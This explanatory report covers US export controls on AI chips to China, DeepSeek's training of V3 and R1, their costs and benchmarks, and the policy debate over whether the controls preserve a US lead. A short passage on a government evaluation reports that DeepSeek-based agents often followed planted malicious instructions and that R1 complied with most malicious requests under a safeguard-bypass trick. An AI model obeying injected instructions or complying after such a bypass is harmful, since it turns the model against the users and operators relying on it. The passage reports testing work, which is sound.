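# Export controls and DeepSeek: can a US lead in AI last?

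## What has the United States restricted, and how have the rules changed?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The restrictions are export controls, which require sellers to get a government licence before sending listed goods to listed countries or companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Officials wanted to keep the chips out of Chinese military work and maintain a US lead in technology. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

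In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. R1 came close to the best American model of its kind, and DeepSeek let anyone download it. Supporters and opponents of US export controls on chips both cited it as evidence. Much of their disagreement is about the lag, the time it takes a Chinese model to match an American model's capability, and whether restricting chips lengthens it. The restrictions have kept changing. DeepSeek built R1 with chips that were legal to sell to China under one version of the rules and needed a licence under the next.

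### Why the controls fall on chips

AI developers need compute, the amount of calculation available to them, at two stages. The first is training, which builds a model by running text through it, comparing its predictions with the real text and adjusting its billions of parameters, repeatedly for weeks. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given date, can take tens of thousands of chips working together. The second stage is inference, which is running the finished model to answer users. One answer takes little compute, but a company with millions of users needs many thousands of chips to serve them. A reasoning model needs more compute per answer because it writes out long working first.

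Chips are easier to restrict than research ideas, which spread through papers and people changing jobs, or text, which is easy to copy. Chips are physical goods that customs officers can count, and few companies can supply the best ones. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of them, and AMD is its main American rival. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures chips for both. The US government can restrict chips made in Taiwan through its foreign direct product rule, which extends licence requirements to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software.

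### The thresholds of 2022 and 2023

BIS issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes restrictions on advanced chips, supercomputers and the manufacture of advanced semiconductors. The manufacturing restrictions mattered because Chinese factories could otherwise have bought the machinery to make substitutes.

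A chip needed a licence if it passed two tests at once. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, and its speed had to reach 4,800 on a scale that BIS now calls total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers processed

Nvidia's A100, its leading data-centre chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, and 624 × 8 is also 4,992. The formula includes bit length because a chip performs more operations per second on shorter numbers, so without a correction its score would depend on which speed the maker chose to quote. The H100, the A100's successor and the first of Nvidia's Hopper generation, performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 15,832. Nvidia's data sheet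 for the H100 lists double that speed because it assumes the chip can skip half the calculations, which involve zeros. BIS counts the speed without this shortcut.

Nvidia slowed the links between its chips without reducing their total processing performance (TPP). It sold China the A800, an A100 with links of 400 GB/s instead of 600, and then the H800, an H100 with links of 400 GB/s instead of 900. Neither needed a licence, because the rules required one only for chips that met both the TPP and link-speed thresholds.

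The H800's slower links made training less efficient. In training, each chip holds part of the model or part of the data, and the chips must keep swapping intermediate results. A chip does no useful work while it waits for results from other chips. Engineers can avoid some of the waiting by having the chips calculate while they transfer data, so how much performance a buyer lost with the H800 depended a good deal on how well its programmers did this.

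A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed the gap. BIS dropped the link-speed test, so a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence however slow its links. It also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop manufacturers from splitting one large chip into several small ones, each below 4,800, and selling customers more of them. A data-centre chip with a TPP of only 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or higher. BIS also set a lower band, starting at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Sellers had to at least notify BIS before shipping chips in that band to China.

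The table applies both rules to Nvidia's specifications.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Restricted for China, 2022 rule | Restricted for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | yes | yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | no | yes |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | yes | yes |
| H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | no | yes |
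| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | no | no |

Nvidia made the H20 in response to the second rule. Its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 32 points under the lower band. The chip's area is 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 2.9, under the alternative limit of 3.2. It is weak for training, with about 15 per cent of the H100's speed, but much better for inference than its TPP suggests, because TPP does not account for memory. A chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each word of an answer, and memory speed often limits it more than arithmetic speed does. The H20's memory delivers 4,000 GB/s, against 3,350 for the standard H100.

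### The AI Diffusion Rule and its slow withdrawal

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its licensing of advanced AI chips from particular countries to the whole world. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy almost freely. China and other countries under a US arms embargo could expect refusal. Each remaining country, including India, Poland and Singapore, got an allocation of 790 million in total processing performance (TPP) through 2027, or about 49,900 H100s. BIS would presume approval of licence applications up to that cap and denial above it.

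Buyers could also get chips outside the allocation. Each could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence, though sellers had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, according to a summary on JD Supra. Data-centre operators could also apply for standing authorisations, with broader terms for companies from allied countries.

The rule also restricted exports of some trained models. Exporting a model's weights, its trained parameters, would need a licence if the developer kept them private and had used more than 10^26 operations in training. That many operations would take 29,000 H100s about 100 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were exempt.

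Almost none of this happened. Exporters did not have to comply with most of the changes until 15 May 2025, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted in *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month BIS, now under the Trump administration, announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. But it published no formal repeal, and the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months.

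Starting in November 2023, sellers needed a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the buyer was a subsidiary in another country. The Diffusion Rule moved that requirement, for the most powerful chips, into its own worldwide scheme. When BIS suspended the scheme, some in the industry were unsure whether the older requirement was suspended too. *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes industry-wide confusion and possible inadvertent violations.

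The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered on 31 May 2026 that the 2023 requirement had applied all along, and that the pause covered only buyers without Chinese headquarters or parents (*Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). Here and in the rules below, what applies to China also applies to Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries. Data-centre operators who were otherwise complying with the law did not have to switch off chips they already had. One unnamed industry source estimated that possibly hundreds of thousands of chips were exported in the meantime, according to a Reuters report carried by Arise News (*US Moves to Block Chinese Firms from Accessing Advanced Nvidia Chips*), but the true number is unclear.

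The formal repeal came only in November 2026, as part of a new rule on foreign data centres. BIS removed the control on model weights and most of the rest, but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Selling to China: the H20 and the H200

While the Diffusion Rule went unenforced, the government reversed its policy on direct sales to China twice. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any chip that matched the H20's memory or link speeds. This addressed the weakness in TPP. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the administration promised licences, and in August President Trump said the government would take 15 per cent of the revenue from these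 sales.

By then Beijing also had objections to Nvidia's chips. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. A likely motive was to push the companies towards Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Although Washington had permitted the sales, Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

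Trump then announced, on 8 December 2025, that Nvidia could sell China the H200, and AMD its MI325X, in return for a 25 per cent fee to the government, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 15,832, but faster memory. By TPP, the government's measure of chip performance, it is nearly seven times as fast as the H20.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put this into a rule in January 2026. Chips still needed a licence, but BIS replaced its presumption of denial, under which officials refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve, with case-by-case review. The change applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The MI325X narrowly qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of about 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation does not qualify. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 and bandwidth of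 about 8,000 GB/s.

To qualify for the easier review, an applicant had to keep the total TPP of each product it shipped to China to no more than half of what it had shipped to customers in the United States. It also had to affirm that the chips were not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and that no party to the sale was on the Entity List, the BIS register of restricted companies (Covington, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy*, 2026). The easier review covered only shipments from the United States to China. The rule keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites elsewhere (Federal Register, 2026). A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

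The number of chips that reached China is hard to establish. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had orders to turn H200s away, and later that month that Beijing had cleared a first batch. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released US licensing records on 19 November 2026. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved 879,868, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026, and the records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Some of the chips may have shipped later.

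Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to a Bloomberg report published by Deccan Chronicle as *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. The sales made up about 2 per cent of Nvidia's reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter.

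Even that trade has now stopped. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive since the resignation of Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for looser controls, told analysts on 17 November that the company's forecast included no licensed Hopper sales to China. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, also reports that Nvidia's outlook for next quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre chips in China.

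### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that were barred from buying advanced chips could still rent time on them. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore install Nvidia's best chips and sell time on them to customers in Beijing. Businesses such as Singapore's Megaspeed did roughly this, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

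The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, restricts remote access to advanced chips in two ways. First, a seller needs a licence for advanced chips, in any country, if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parents in China. Second, sellers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt from this second requirement if the seller meets reporting conditions.

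"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s at 15,832 TPP each, or some 330 of the newer B200s. That is very little for training. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that the Diffusion Rule set as its threshold for a controlled model. The limit covers a single data centre or a group of "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Chinese companies could apparently still rent up to about 760 H100s at each of several unconnected sites. This would help little with training a large model, because the chips must constantly exchange data, but it could work well for serving users, because separate copies of a finished model can run at separate sites.

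The control also applies to chips already abroad. An operator that starts serving Chinese customers above the limit needs a licence, even if it bought the hardware for another purpose. Operators that were doing so before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. BIS reviews applications case by case. It exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. The same rule also made it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories.

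The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, rather than Commerce, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former State Department official, called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that the White House had forced the rule on a reluctant department. The policy may soon change again. On 20 November Trump told reporters, "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries", which goes well beyond the rule. He gave no details and said he had not yet briefed his officials, EconoTimes reported in *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

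## How did DeepSeek build R1, and how close did it come to the best American model?

DeepSeek is a research company in Hangzhou that belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. Liang Wenfeng, one of the fund's founders, started DeepSeek in 2023 and runs it. The company built R1 in two stages. It first trained V3, a general-purpose model released in December 2024, on a very large body of text. It then trained V3 further on problems with checkable answers, which taught the model to reason at length. The first stage took about 95 per cent of the chip time DeepSeek reported for both stages.

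### V3, the base model

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), according to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Engineers call this design a mixture of experts. Most of the model's layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. One more expert processes every token. The model can therefore store as much as a very large model while doing only as much arithmetic as a much smaller one.

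*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts the computation needed to train V3 at 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which, unlike V3, uses all its parameters for every token. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.7 × 10^24 operations. That is less than 4 per cent of the 10^26 operations at which the Diffusion Rule would have started to control a model's weights.

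### Working around the slow links

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. V3 is a mixture of experts, an awkward design for the H800 because the links between chips are slow. V3's experts are spread across 64 chips in eight servers, and each token's data has to travel to its experts and back in layer after layer. DeepSeek found that this communication would take about as long as the calculation.

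The eight chips inside each server exchange data over NVLink, the connection that Nvidia had slowed to make the H800. Servers exchange data over a separate, slower network, which gives each chip about 50 GB/s in each direction, compared with 200 GB/s for the slowed NVLink.

To keep chips from waiting for data, DeepSeek relied mainly on a schedule it called DualPipe, which pairs two batches of text at different points in the training process. A chip calculates on one batch while the other's data is in transit, and DeepSeek reported that nearly all communication took place during calculation. The engineers also limited each token to experts on at most four of the eight servers. A token's data crosses the slow network once for each server it is sent to, and NVLink then passes it to the right chips within that server, so the limit halved the worst-case traffic between servers.

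They also avoided tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits single calculations across several chips and needs fast links inside the server. They did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles a chip's speed. Sending tokens to their experts in 8 bits also halved that part of the traffic. In trials on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit result.

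These workarounds diverted up to 20 of each chip's 132 processing units from calculating to managing data transfers. The network had room for 16,384 chips, but DeepSeek connected just over two thousand, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to "policy and regulatory constraints".

### How R1 learned to reason

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score, and is adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek used a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which it had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Guo, Yang and colleagues, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describe each training step in detail:

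1. The model receives 32 questions and writes 16 answers to each, with its reasoning.
2. A program scores every answer by fixed rules. A maths answer gets 1 if its final result matches the known solution and 0 if it does not. Code has to pass a set of tests. The model also gets a reward for laying out its reasoning and answer in the required format.
3. The program compares each answer with the others to the same question:

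   advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

4. The training software adjusts the parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. It limits how far the model can move at once.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers to a maths problem are right, and ignore the reward for format. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore needs problems that the model can solve sometimes but not always.

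The usual alternative, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second model, often as large as the first, to predict the score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves a lot of memory and compute.

DeepSeek first applied this method to V3's base version, without showing it any worked examples of reasoning, and called the result R1-Zero. DeepSeek's Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), reports that over 10,400 training steps the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check and revise its work. The word "wait", nearly absent early in training, became common after step 8,000.

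Nobody had programmed these behaviors, but V3's training text may already have contained examples of them. DeepSeek acknowledged that the text included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. It said it had not deliberately added such material during the last phase of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model is trained on general text.

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3's base version and trained it on a few thousand readable examples, most of them cleaned-up answers from R1-Zero. It then repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. The resulting model produced about 600,000 correct worked solutions, to which DeepSeek added 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. DeepSeek then retrained the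 base version on the combined set and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

The extra work mostly improved R1's answers to everyday requests. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of responses to general requests, R1 scored 87.6, compared with 24.7 for R1-Zero. R1 scored only two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 71.5 per cent, about four points lower than R1-Zero.

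### What the $5.6 million covers

On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia lost about $600 billion of its market value, and DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Investors feared that if a leading model cost as little as DeepSeek's figures suggested, AI companies would buy fewer chips.

The famous $5.6 million figure is for V3. DeepSeek calculated it from chip hours, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour, and later published the equivalent figure for R1.

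| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final training as an assistant | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: making the example data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

R1 therefore added only $294,000 to the cost of a base model that DeepSeek already had. Both figures cover only the final runs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the base model's total leaves out earlier research and experiments on the design and data. R1's total likewise has no entry for the trials DeepSeek ran with A100s on a smaller model before attempting the full-size one. Neither total includes salaries.

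DeepSeek also needed the chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 H800s would cost about $61 million, eleven times the headline figure, before any spending on buildings or networks. These chips were probably a small part of what DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, owned. High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the first controls, according to a Financial Times report cited in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

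The best-known outside estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip consultancy that relied on anonymous industry sources. It estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had about 50,000 Hopper chips (10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s) and 10,000 A100s, and had spent $1.63 billion on servers, nearly 300 times the $5.6 million. The chip count overstates their computing power because most of the Hopper chips were slow H20s. By arithmetic speed, all 60,000 chips together would equal about 27,600 H100s.

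The $5.6 million figure is a reasonable estimate of the cost of renting chips and repeating V3's final training run if one already knew exactly what to do, but it doesn't measure the cost of building a company that could do it.

### Did DeepSeek really use H800s?

If DeepSeek had trained R1 on smuggled H100s, it would have had a motive to lie about it, because the H100 was never legal to sell to China. Some Chinese media reported that R1's training did use H100s, and SemiAnalysis's estimate of DeepSeek's chips includes 10,000 of them.

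But the evidence mostly supports DeepSeek's claim that it trained V3 on H800s. As the analyst Ben Thompson pointed out, many of the model's engineering choices make the most sense for a company with slow links between its chips, a problem the H100 largely avoids. CSIS also cites reporting by The Information that demand for smuggled chips was negligible while the H800 was on sale, because the legal chips were nearly as good.

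The reported hours are also physically plausible. To perform 3.7 × 10^24 operations in 2.664 million chip hours, each H800 would have needed to average about 386 trillion operations per second. This is 39 per cent of the chip's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, an ordinary rate for a well-run cluster, and DeepSeek also used 8-bit arithmetic, which has a higher peak. Anyone can download V3 and count its parameters, but the only source for the amount of training text is DeepSeek.

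Nvidia's records offer some further support, though less than they appear to. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical help with its H800s, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). The letter, published by the House Select Committee on China (2026), quotes an internal Nvidia report that V3 needed 2.788 million H800 hours. The quotation matches a sentence in DeepSeek's technical report word for word, so Nvidia's staff may have copied it. Still, people who had helped to tune the training would probably have known which chips it ran on.

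So V3 was very likely trained on H800s. The evidence that R1 was too depends more on DeepSeek's own account, but the reported training run needed only 512 H800s for less than two weeks, so DeepSeek did not need better chips. It could still have used H100s to serve users or to run the experiments that its published costs omit.

### R1 against o1

The best American model was OpenAI's o1. *DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for R1 and o1 on ten benchmarks, with V3's for comparison. All are percentages except the Codeforces ratings, which work like chess ratings.

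| Benchmark | Task | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition maths | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | competition maths | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | recent programming problems | 36.2 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Codeforces | programming contests | 1,134 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing real software bugs | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | editing code in several languages | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
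| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| MMLU | general knowledge | 88.5 | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| DROP | reading comprehension | 91.6 | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

Each model is ahead on five benchmarks. R1 leads by at most 2.5 points, and by less than one question out of 30 on AIME. Some of o1's leads are much larger, especially on factual recall and code editing. R1 was about equal to o1 on tasks where reinforcement learning had clear answers to work with, and somewhat behind elsewhere.

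DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports because OpenAI's service was hard to reach from mainland China. Differences in test conditions could easily account for a gap of a point or two. Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers from two unnamed models, provided some independent evidence that R1 was close to o1. On 24 January 2025, R1 tied for first place there with o1 and a Google model, after an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers.

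DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, just over four months after OpenAI released o1-preview (12 September 2024) and less than seven weeks after the full o1 (5 December). The four-month gap is the better measure of capability, because OpenAI had o1 before releasing it. In September, it reported that the unreleased model averaged 74 per cent on AIME, not far below R1's eventual score. However, DeepSeek had put an early version of R1 online on 20 November and said it matched o1-preview in maths, which would be a lag of ten weeks.

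R1 came close to the best American reasoning model on sale, but OpenAI had already announced a stronger one, o3, on 20 December 2024. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 96.7 per cent on AIME, but did not release the model until April 2025.

### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. It compared R1, an updated R1 from May 2025 and the newer V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reports that the best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's strongest, on almost every one of the 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more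 tasks.

Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that GPT-5 mini cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar results, despite DeepSeek's reputation for low prices. This figure compares the cost of using the finished models and doesn't show what DeepSeek spent on training.

The security results were worse. CAISI ran the models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and planted malicious instructions for them to encounter. Agents built on the updated R1, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on leading American models. When testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, the updated R1 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading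 Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

CAISI belongs to the department that enforces the export controls, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented its findings as proof that "American AI dominates", so its choice of tests and its tone call for some caution. But timing is unlikely to explain the performance gap, since GPT-5 and V3.1 both came out in August 2025. Despite the gap, downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January.

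## What do supporters and opponents of the controls conclude from R1?

Two commentaries published on 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1, drew opposite conclusions about the controls. Dario Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argued that R1 made them more important. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argued that they might be speeding up China's progress, because Chinese engineers were learning to do more with less compute.

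Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek and gains if DeepSeek is short of chips. Jensen Huang, the best-known opponent of the controls, ran Nvidia, which lost sales because of them. Either could still be right despite these interests, but some of their figures come only from their own companies.

### Was V3 unusually cheap?

Amodei argued that the low cost of V3, the base model for R1, fitted a familiar trend. Developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less compute, and chips keep improving. He guessed that together these cut the cost of training such a model about fourfold a year.

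Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Amodei considered better than V3, for "a few $10M's" nine to twelve months earlier. He put V3 behind Sonnet by about a factor of two, meaning that half of Sonnet's budget would have bought a model as good as V3 at the time. After a year of falling costs, an eighth should have been enough:

expected cost of V3 = cost of Sonnet ÷ (4 × 2)

Amodei did not give Sonnet's exact cost. If it was $40 million, the trend predicts $5 million for V3, a little less than the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported. The table keeps the $40 million and varies the other two numbers. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated the threefold rate, which CSIS cites. The lowest rate comes from a 2020 paper by Amodei's team. Both rates count gains from better algorithms but not from better chips.

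| Assumptions | Yearly fall in cost | V3's shortfall in quality | Predicted cost of V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's estimates | 4× | 2× | $5.0 million |
| V3 as good as Sonnet | 4× | none | $10.0 million |
| Epoch AI's rate | 3× | 2× | $6.7 million |
| 2020 rate | 1.68× | 2× | $11.9 million |

Even on the assumptions most favorable to DeepSeek, V3 cost about half what the trend predicts. That is very good engineering, but it is far less than the several-hundredfold difference people got by comparing $5.6 million with the billions American companies spend. Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS report of March 2025, also concluded that the cost was on trend, but he was surprised that a Chinese company had achieved it, a fact Amodei called "geopolitically significant".

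Amodei did not expect cheaper training to reduce demand for chips, because companies spend the savings on better models. In his made-up example, $1 million buys a model that solves 20 per cent of important coding tasks, $10 million buys 40 per cent and $100 million buys 60 per cent. A company that learns to train twice as efficiently will keep spending $100 million and get a model that would previously have cost $200 million. If Chinese and American companies know the same techniques, the ones with more chips will have the better models.

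Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing 4.6 times a year and that better algorithms brought a further gain of 3 times a year, or 13.8 times combined. At that pace, a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips and equally good algorithms would be roughly ten and a half months behind (log 10 ÷ log 13.8 = 0.88 years). With a hundredth of the chips, it would be about 21 months behind. The delay therefore stays constant if the ratio of chips does, and grows only if the shortage gets worse.

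### The delayed effect of the controls

Allen attributed much of DeepSeek's success to mistakes in the first rule, of October 2022. Government sources told CSIS that officials had expected Chinese buyers to be left with Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017, and had assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a better chip that complied. The officials did not know that Nvidia could alter chips it had already made. Nvidia's chips contain electrical fuses that let it disable faulty parts, and it made the A800 by blowing some of these fuses on finished A100s to slow the links between chips.

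Former officials said the administration understood by December 2022 that the rule was not working as intended, but did not fix it until October 2023. In the 12 months through October 2023, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion, though this includes some chips that few people use for AI. Buyers could keep using their chips for years. On this view, R1 shows what Chinese developers could do with chips bought before the fix.

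Amodei added that the controls were not designed to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips. He argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of purchases but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion.

He also denied that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations. This is less convincing, because several of V3's features, such as the limit on how many servers each token could be sent to, were direct responses to slow connections. His forecast also assumed that the controls would be well enforced. Since then, the US government has approved licences for nearly 880,000 chips, and US officials have asserted that DeepSeek trained its V4 model on smuggled Blackwells.

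DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire took the release as evidence that the controls were working. In its own paper, DeepSeek put V4 three to six months behind the best models, and McGuire put the US lead at about seven months. DeepSeek admitted that it lacked the chips to offer the larger version of V4 to most customers. McGuire argued that closing the remaining loopholes would extend the lead to years.

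The admission is strong evidence that a chip shortage limits what DeepSeek can sell. There is much less evidence for a US lead of years, because nobody has yet seen what happens under tight controls.

### What DeepSeek's founder says about chips

Supporters of the controls often quote Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also estimated that China's best developers needed four times as much compute as the world's best to get the same result. He attributed half of that disadvantage to model design and training methods and half to less efficient use of data.

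Other Chinese executives have made similar complaints. In June 2026 Senate testimony posted on the Hudson Institute's website, former US official David Feith said that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had all publicly called access to chips a major constraint.

Liang apparently went further at a 2026 meeting with investors, attributing all the differences from the United States in talent, models and applications to compute. Zhang describes minutes of the meeting in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. According to the minutes, DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, a much longer lag than the V4 paper gave. It had computing resources equivalent to about 20,000 Hopper chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the minutes.

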